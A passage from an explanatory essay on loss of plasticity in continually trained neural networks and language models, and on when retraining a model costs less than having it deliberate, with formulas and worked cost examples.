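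### Telling causes from symptoms

Several of these changes usually happen together, so it is hard to tell which ones stop a network from learning. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on the scrambled digits with several common methods and compared each with ordinary training.

| Method | Dead units | Size of weights | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights (L2) | Keep increasing | Stops growing | Lower | Smaller |
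| Shrinking weights and adding noise | Fewer | Stops growing | Lower | Almost none |
| Dropout, which switches off random units | Similar | Similar | Similar | Larger |
| Adam, a widely used optimizer | About 60 per cent | Similar | Drops early | Severe |

Stopping the growth of the weights reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it, which is evidence that growth is one cause. The method that nearly eliminated the loss produced a lower rank than ordinary training, so low rank did not prevent learning. Dropout made the loss worse without changing any of the three measures much, so there must be at least one other cause.

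The case for dead units as a cause is stronger, because a unit with no gradient cannot learn and methods that keep units alive reduce the loss of plasticity. Those methods usually change the weights in other ways too, so the experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from keeping units alive. The curvature explanation covers more cases, but it nearly restates the problem because it does not explain what flattens the loss surface.

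In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove that a high rank does not guarantee plasticity. They construct a network whose features cover, for example, 98 of 100 possible directions, and a task that depends entirely on a direction the features miss. The gradient is zero, so the network never improves at any learning rate, while a wide enough random network can remove almost all of its loss in one step. The example is artificial, but it shows why a measure computed without the new task can mislead. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability across samples. In two standard tests, this predicted how networks would rank in learning ability more accurately than the older measures did. But it requires labelled examples of the new task, so it cannot be used to warn of lost plasticity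 before the environment changes.

### Remedies and their costs

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. After each ordinary training step, it does the following in every layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates the unit's usefulness, u, to 0.99u + 0.01 × (size of the unit's output) × (total size of its outgoing weights).
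2. It multiplies the number of units above a minimum age by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running count.
3. When the count passes 1, it picks the least useful unit above the minimum age. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, usefulness and age to zero, and subtracts one from the count.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. Without the minimum age, it would be the least useful unit and the next to be replaced. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the replacement rate was 1 in 100,000, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 steps. Replacing units this way eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test. It also kept the robot on the unchanging floor improving for all 50 million steps, but only when combined with a slight penalty on large weights. Without that penalty,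 the results depended heavily on the settings.

Simpler methods act on all the weights at once. A penalty on large weights kept networks improving over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, but in the robot it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Shrink and perturb, the second method in the table, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and adds random noise. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, and too little had no effect. Another method adds a penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the initial weights. This keeps the network near a point from which it could learn well, but it may rule out good solutions further away. A full reset restores plasticity but discards everything the weights had stored.

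Two methods from 2026 target the geometry of the weights. A layer's weight matrix W stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it in others, by factors called singular values. If these all equal 1, W is an isometry, and signals and gradients pass through it without growing or fading. One method, by Rosseau and colleagues, adds a penalty of ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pulls every singular value towards 1. The penalty also pushes the weights of different units towards right angles, so when a live unit's weights move, a dead unit's weights have to move too, which can revive it. The method took a few per cent more time and 4 to 5 per cent more memory. In one test, agents cycled 20 times through four small Atari-style games, for 1.2 billion steps in all. Agents trained with ordinary PPO gradually lost the ability to learn, but those trained with the penalty did not.

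*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when new data arrive. It replaces the weight matrix W with the nearest isometry, W(WᵀW)^(−½), whose singular values are all 1. To approximate this, it repeatedly changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which brings a value of 0.5 to 1.000, to three decimal places, in five rounds. The method adds less than 1 per cent to training time. When networks trained on a tenth of an image collection and then on all of it, FIRE gave the best accuracy in two of three tests. In the third, which used a vision transformer, a method that decides from the data how far to shrink each weight did better.

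In the same image tests, continual backpropagation and other methods that reset individual units did poorly. Han and colleagues suggest that these methods keep a network able to fit new data but do less for generalization. But Dohare and colleagues also measured accuracy on unseen images, so the best remedy seems to depend on the network and the sequence of data. FIRE assumes that the old data are still available for training, so its results do not show how much a network would forget without them.

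### If the world changes gradually

Most of these experiments switch abruptly from one task to another, whereas language, prices and worn machine parts usually change gradually. Liu and Mou tested whether the abruptness causes the loss of plasticity. They gave images of digits random labels and drew new ones for each task. With abrupt changes, a network's accuracy on its training data fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2 per cent, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Larger steps helped less. Gradual change also helped in tests of generalization and in two artificial language tasks, where it matched or beat the best existing remedies.

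Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a short way, so training can follow them, while an abrupt change may leave the network stuck in a poor solution. The proof assumes much of what a developer would want to know, namely that every new task has a solution close to the last one and just as good. Blending the labels also passes through a midpoint where every label is equally likely, which may itself wipe out some of what the network had memorized. That cannot explain the whole effect, because mixing examples from the old and new tasks also worked.

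Networks can lose plasticity even when change is slow. In another experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the inputs drifted one bit at a time, yet the error rose for every type of unit they tried, and for some types it reached the level of a linear model. The networks had only five hidden units, too few to represent the target fully, so they had to keep adjusting. This result and the robot's collapse on the unchanging floor suggest that abrupt changes worsen the loss of plasticity but are not necessary for it.

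In simulations with bodies of slowly varying mass and slippery floors, Chua and colleagues compared methods that restore plasticity, such as continual backpropagation or resetting the last layer halfway through training, with methods that protect what the network has learned, such as elastic weight consolidation. The protective methods consistently did better, and making the other networks larger did not close the gap. The most successful protective method keeps several copies of the weights, each changing more slowly than the one before, and pulls neighbouring copies toward each other.

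The researchers conclude that instability limits performance under smooth drift more than a lack of plasticity does, but they did not measure plasticity directly. A reset can restore a network's ability to learn and still lower its score, because it also destroys useful knowledge. In their main experiments, the drift followed a noisy wave, so earlier conditions kept returning and old knowledge became useful again. Protection still helped when the drift was not periodic. For a policy that faces steady, gentle drift, forgetting is probably a more urgent problem than loss of plasticity.

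### Do large language models lose plasticity?

The updates by Öncel and colleagues only hinted that heavily trained language models learn less. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, through its pretraining. The model kept improving as its pretraining text grew to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, though, the version with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower at following them than the version with 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on reasoning and general questions, scoring about the same as a version with half as much pretraining. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

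The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single training run and differed in their final learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training small models from scratch, and the pattern remained. They also found that adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so a heavily trained model loses more of its earlier ability for each bit of new learning. A lower learning rate limits the damage but also limits what the model can learn. Much of this is forgetting rather than an inability to learn, but the developer still ends up with a worse model after the update.

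In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Training on the other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model learned it more slowly. The smallest model began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh.

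The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins roughly follows

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore postpones the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a billion parameters the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, not far from where OLMo-1B began to suffer, and for 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations from much smaller models, and the effect was small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure it.

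Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models too eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The largest of the three became slower than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The researchers checked the networks for the usual signs of plasticity loss and found no reliable one. In one model the weights grew while it was still getting better at learning, and in another they shrank while it was getting worse.

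A few remedies have worked in language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a stronger pull towards small weights in pretraining can make a model worse at predicting text but better after fine-tuning, so a developer who chose settings by pretraining loss alone would reject it. Han and colleagues tested FIRE on a 100-million-parameter GPT model trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on a broader mix of text. FIRE did better than continuing without a remedy, even after long initial training. A full reset did worse than either, because losing the model's knowledge hurt performance more than restoring plasticity helped.

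### The price of learning again

When a developer keeps updating one network, loss of plasticity increases the computation each update needs. Suppose each update needs 2 per cent more computation than the last to reach the same quality. The 36th update then takes twice as much as the first, and all 36 together take as much as 52 updates would have without the increase. Judging by the isometry methods, preventing the loss adds at most a few per cent to the computation for each update, so it would soon save more than it adds. Training a new network each time also avoids the problem, but every update then requires the full computation of training from scratch.

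How much loss of plasticity matters depends on how the system learns. For an agent that updates its weights every few steps for millions of steps, it can determine whether learning works at all, as it did for the walking robot. For a large language model that gets a handful of updates before it is replaced, the evidence so far suggests that the added effect is small and begins in pretraining. Training OLMo-1B on its last 700 billion tokens took about 30 per cent as much computation as training it on the first 2.3 trillion, and made the fine-tuned model worse.

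## The running cost of retraining compared with deliberating

A developer whose policy has become outdated can retrain it, have the system deliberate instead, or accept worse performance. If the environment never changed, one training run would serve every decision, so the choice between training and deliberating would depend on the total number of decisions. When the environment drifts, training has to be repeated, and the choice depends on how many decisions the policy makes before it needs the next update.

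### The retraining problem

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the costs of retraining and of keeping an old model into one sum. Time is divided into T periods. In each period the model makes N predictions, each wrong prediction costs e, and the developer may retrain for a charge of c. If the developer retrains r times, then

total cost = eN × (αr + the sum of the error rates in all T periods), where α = c/(eN).

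The error rate in each period is that of the most recently trained model. The ratio α expresses the retraining charge c in terms of errors, so at α = 0.5, retraining once counts as much as getting half of one period's predictions wrong. The charge includes computation, collecting and cleaning data, paying the experts who deploy the model, and the risk that comes with any new model.

Suppose a fraud detector checks 100,000 payments a month, each mistake costs $2, and retraining costs $100,000. Then α is 0.5. To find out whether retraining is worth considering at all, let L be the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule contains at most

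T − √(α/L)

retrainings. If a month of newer data changes the detector's error rate by at most 1 percentage point, L is 0.01. Over eight months the limit is 8 − √50, or 0.93. That is less than one, so the developer should keep the old model.

A detector retrained in the fourth month has data four months newer than the original's and is used for five months. It can lower the error rate by at most 4 points in each of those months, saving at most $40,000. Retraining once in any other month would save no more. Retraining every month would save at most $72,000 and cost $800,000.

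The limit is loose over longer periods. Over 24 months it would allow this developer 16 retrainings. It also requires an estimate of L, which is hard to know in advance. On one artificial data set, the formula ruled out retraining when α was above 0.96, but a schedule chosen with perfect foresight already stopped retraining at about 0.5. (The formula fails when α is smaller than L. Retraining in every period can then be best, but the limit falls just short of T.)

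### Measuring staleness and forecasting it

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduced an earlier method, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), which takes account of what users ask. The paper gives the example of an estate agency that predicts house prices. If the prices of studio flats change but customers ask only about mansions, retraining gains the agency very little. CARA therefore gives more weight to a model's errors on recent examples that resemble users' current questions, then subtracts the error on the model's training data, weighted the same way. If users merely start asking harder questions, both errors rise and the difference stays small, so the model does not appear stale.

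The operator states how many wrong answers one retraining is worth, and CARA uses past data to find the retraining rule with the lowest total cost. One version retrains when current staleness passes a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and a third at regular intervals. On data about Australian electricity prices, the first version cost on average 8 per cent more than the best schedule chosen in hindsight. ADWIN, a drift detector that looks for differences between older and newer data, cost 286 per cent more. It was more accurate than CARA, at 72 per cent against 68, but it retrained 20 times on average, compared with 2.4 for CARA. Never retraining cost only 17 per cent more than the best schedule. The comparison favours CARA somewhat, because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used CARA's own measure of staleness to calculate every method's cost.

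Regol and colleagues argue that CARA works poorly when the data change a lot, and they forecast errors instead. Their method fits a simple regression to the error rates of a few past models at later dates, then uses it to predict the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained. Because these forecasts are uncertain, the method compares pessimistic estimates, retraining if the 95th percentile of the predicted total cost is lower with retraining than without.

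The researchers tested the new method over eight periods on seven data sets, five of them real, and added up the costs over a range of values of α. The method had the lowest cost on six data sets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays. The advantage over the next best method was 18 per cent on wildlife photographs and 5 per cent on electricity prices, but only about 0.1 per cent on restaurant and hotel reviews. The method retrained too rarely when retraining cost little. On the electricity data with α = 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average, compared with 5.6 times under the best schedule in hindsight. Developers don't need a precise value of α, however. On the one data set where the researchers tested this, only a large mistake in α raised the cost by more than 1 per cent.

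### How often to retrain, and when to deliberate instead

Neither method includes the option of deliberating. A simple illustrative calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how that option changes the choice.

Suppose retraining costs c, the policy makes N decisions a day, and the loss from staleness on each decision grows by ℓ for every day since the last retraining. Retraining every τ days costs c/τ a day. The policy's average age is τ/2, so staleness costs Nℓτ/2 a day. The total,

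c/τ + Nℓτ/2,

is smallest when the two parts are equal. This gives

- a best interval of √(2c/(Nℓ)) days;
- a cost per decision of √(2cℓ/N).

Now let d be the extra cost of deliberating on one decision instead of using the stored answer, and suppose for the moment that deliberation removes all staleness. Retraining is cheaper when √(2cℓ/N) is less than d, which means when

N > 2cℓ/d².

If retraining costs $10,000, the loss per decision grows by $0.0001 a day, and deliberating costs an extra cent per decision, then retraining at the best interval costs less than deliberating when there are more than 20,000 decisions a day.

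| Decisions a day | Best retraining interval | Cost per decision with retraining | Cost per decision with deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 316 days | 3.2 cents | 1 cent |
| 20,000 | 100 days | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 200,000 | 32 days | 0.32 cents | 1 cent |
| 2,000,000 | 10 days | 0.1 cents | 1 cent |

Wide deployment favours retraining because the cost of each update is spread over more decisions. If ten companies each made 5,000 decisions a day with their own policies, deliberating would be cheaper for each of them than retraining. If they faced the same drift and shared one policy, each update would cover 50,000 decisions a day, and retraining would be cheaper.

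Faster drift raises the threshold in proportion. If ℓ doubles, the policy must make 40,000 decisions a day for retraining to be worthwhile, because it goes stale faster while deliberation costs the same.

Cheaper computing also favours deliberation. If c and d both halve, the threshold doubles to 40,000. Deliberation then costs half as much, but the cost of relying on retraining falls by only about 30 per cent, because part of that cost is the loss from outdated answers, and cheaper computing does not reduce the harm from each wrong answer. To keep the threshold unchanged when d halves, c would have to fall to a quarter of its original value.

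A developer below the threshold may still have a usable policy from an earlier training run. It makes sense to use that policy until the daily growth in staleness adds up to the cost of deliberating, and then to switch permanently to deliberation. The switch comes after d/ℓ days, which is 100 days in the example.

### What computing costs in 2026

The price of deliberation has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27 per cent of the problems right on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. The rate of decline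 also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls by a factor of 24.5 on one mathematics test and 3.23 on another. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in general use.

In the example above, a fivefold fall in d alone would raise the threshold from 20,000 to 500,000 decisions a day. If c fell fivefold as well, the threshold would be 100,000. Hardware trends may also favour deliberation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If costs followed capacity, d would fall by a factor of 4.6 and c by a factor of 2.6, raising the threshold about eightfold.

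The cost of a new model is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer who is only refreshing an existing model can skip many of those experiments, so c should be closer to the cost of a final run than to the whole budget.

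Even so, that cost can be very large. If one refresh cost $500 million, about as much as OpenAI's final runs in 2024 combined, and ℓ and d kept their values from the example, retraining would be worthwhile only above a billion decisions a day. Continuing to train an existing model instead of starting from scratch lowers both c (by a factor of 2.6 in the TiC-LM experiments) and the threshold by the same factor. Nobody has published a value of ℓ in dollars for a leading language model, so the true threshold could be far higher or lower.

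Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier, the figures were $1.02 billion and $1.20 billion. Development costs therefore grew faster than serving costs, even as Anthropic gained customers. These figures don't show whether retraining or deliberation was better value, because development spending pays for greater capability as well as fresher knowledge, and serving covers both quick answers and long reasoning.

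Cheaper chips may not make retraining cheaper at the leading companies, which tend to use more computing as its price falls. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If c rises while d falls, the threshold rises even faster than in the example.

### Sudden changes: a schedule or an alarm

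A regular interval suits a world that drifts steadily. If the world stays the same for months and then changes overnight, retraining on a schedule wastes money before the change and may respond too late afterwards. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when

the probability that the world has changed > (cost of an unnecessary update) / (cost of missing a change).

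If an update costs $10,000 and a missed change would cost $50,000, the developer should retrain once the probability of a change passes 20 per cent. The developer can start with a higher estimate of that probability around events that often bring changes, such as a product launch or a new pricing policy.

Alarms are difficult to tune. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a regular retraining schedule with two kinds of alarm in a simulation. A simple linear classifier processed 10,000 examples, and the drift began halfway through. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a fixed level, and the other was ADWIN. Each method could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives accuracy after the drift began, for classifiers that stayed frozen between retrainings.

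| Method | Sudden change | Gradual change | Conditions that alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error alarm | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retraining | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The error alarm used up most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began, and ADWIN often missed gradual change. The schedule always had about half of its retrainings left at the midpoint. With alternating conditions the alarms did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Slower training raised the error alarm's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent after a sudden change, because the alarm could not start a new retraining while another was under way and so had more of them left when the change came.

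Much of the schedule's advantage therefore comes from the strict limit on retrainings. A developer who could always pay for another update would lose money on false alarms but could still respond to the real change. In studies that charge for each retraining, threshold rules do better than schedules. In the tests by Regol and colleagues, CARA's regular schedule had a higher total cost than both of its threshold rules on six of the seven data sets. The difference may arise because CARA sets its thresholds to minimize total cost, whereas Dasari set the alarms mainly to avoid false triggers.

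When Dasari also let the classifier make a small update after every example, its accuracy after the drift was about 77 per cent with every method, and also with no full retraining. For a linear model that is given the correct label immediately after each prediction, c is close to zero and there is no need to decide when to retrain. This result may not carry over to large networks, which face forgetting and loss of plasticity when they update continually.

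### Delays before an update takes effect

A newly trained policy is already somewhat out of date. Its developers first had to collect data, then train, test and deploy it. If this takes δ days, every decision has an extra loss of ℓδ, however often they retrain. Retraining is then cheaper only if

√(2cℓ/N) + ℓδ < d.

With the numbers used above, a delay of 50 days raises the threshold from 20,000 to 80,000 decisions a day. With a delay of 100 days or more, retraining is never cheaper than deliberating, because staleness already costs at least a cent per decision when each new policy is deployed.

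Faster chips cannot shorten every delay. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan, and Dasari did not test delayed outcomes of this kind. Deliberation does not supply the missing outcomes either, though a deliberating system can take account of this week's news about employment or interest rates.

Slow training and deployment can also reduce the number of updates. In Dasari's simulation, one schedule called for retraining every 500 steps, but each update took 520 steps to train and deploy, so the system skipped every other planned update.

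### When deliberation goes stale too

The threshold of 20,000 assumed that deliberation removes all staleness. In practice a planner takes its map, its value estimates or its goal from training, and these go out of date as well. Suppose deliberation removes only part of the staleness, so that the loss per decision still grows by sℓ a day, where s is between 0 and 1. The developer then has to pay for deliberation and for occasional retraining, and the threshold becomes

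N > 2cℓ(1 − √s)²/d².

If a quarter of the staleness remains, the threshold falls from 20,000 to 5,000 decisions a day. At that volume, retraining alone costs 2 cents per decision. Deliberation costs the same, with 1 cent going to deliberating and 1 cent to keeping the planner up to date. If deliberation relies entirely on outdated beliefs, all the staleness remains (s = 1) and deliberating does not reduce the effect of drift.

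Retraining may not remove all staleness. If deploying the new policy shifts the data it was fitted to, the loss from staleness starts above zero and the developer has to retrain sooner.

### Changes that affect one user

Some drift affects only one person. If a travel assistant's client develops a fear of flying, only that client's decisions benefit from an update, so N is perhaps 50 a day even if the assistant has millions of users. Rearranging the threshold shows that retraining for this client is worthwhile only if it costs less than Nd²/(2ℓ), or $25 in the example. A small adapter for one user might cost that little, but retraining the shared model would not. A note in the assistant's memory could be cheaper than either, if the assistant uses it at each booking.

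The same reasoning applies when a change affects a few kinds of question. A system could use stored answers for most questions and deliberate only on those the change affects. If 5 per cent of questions need deliberation, the average cost in the example falls from 1 cent per decision to 0.05 cents. But the system has to recognize which questions those are.

### The cost of testing again

Any update can break something that worked before, as happened in the experiments by Öncel and colleagues. Developers therefore have to test an updated model on old tasks as well as new ones, and if it has learned to refuse harmful requests, they also have to retest its refusals. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* includes these regressions and the risks of deployment in the cost of an unnecessary update. Regol and colleagues expect α to be high where mistakes are serious enough to require extensive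 checks.

Testing costs are part of c, so they raise the threshold and make updates less frequent. If testing doubles c, the best interval becomes about 40 per cent longer. Testing also strengthens the effect of cheaper computing on the threshold. Suppose $6,000 of the $10,000 cost of retraining pays for people to test the model. When computing costs halve, c falls only to $8,000, while the cost of deliberating falls to half a cent. The threshold rises to 64,000 decisions a day, instead of the 40,000 it would reach if all of c halved. If AI systems took over much of the testing, its cost would fall with the price of computing and this extra effect would shrink.

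Deliberation also adds testing costs. A system that plans with a new map or reads new documents can behave differently without any change to its weights. Developers who test only after retraining could miss this. If they also test whenever the system's sources change, they lose part of the saving from deliberation.
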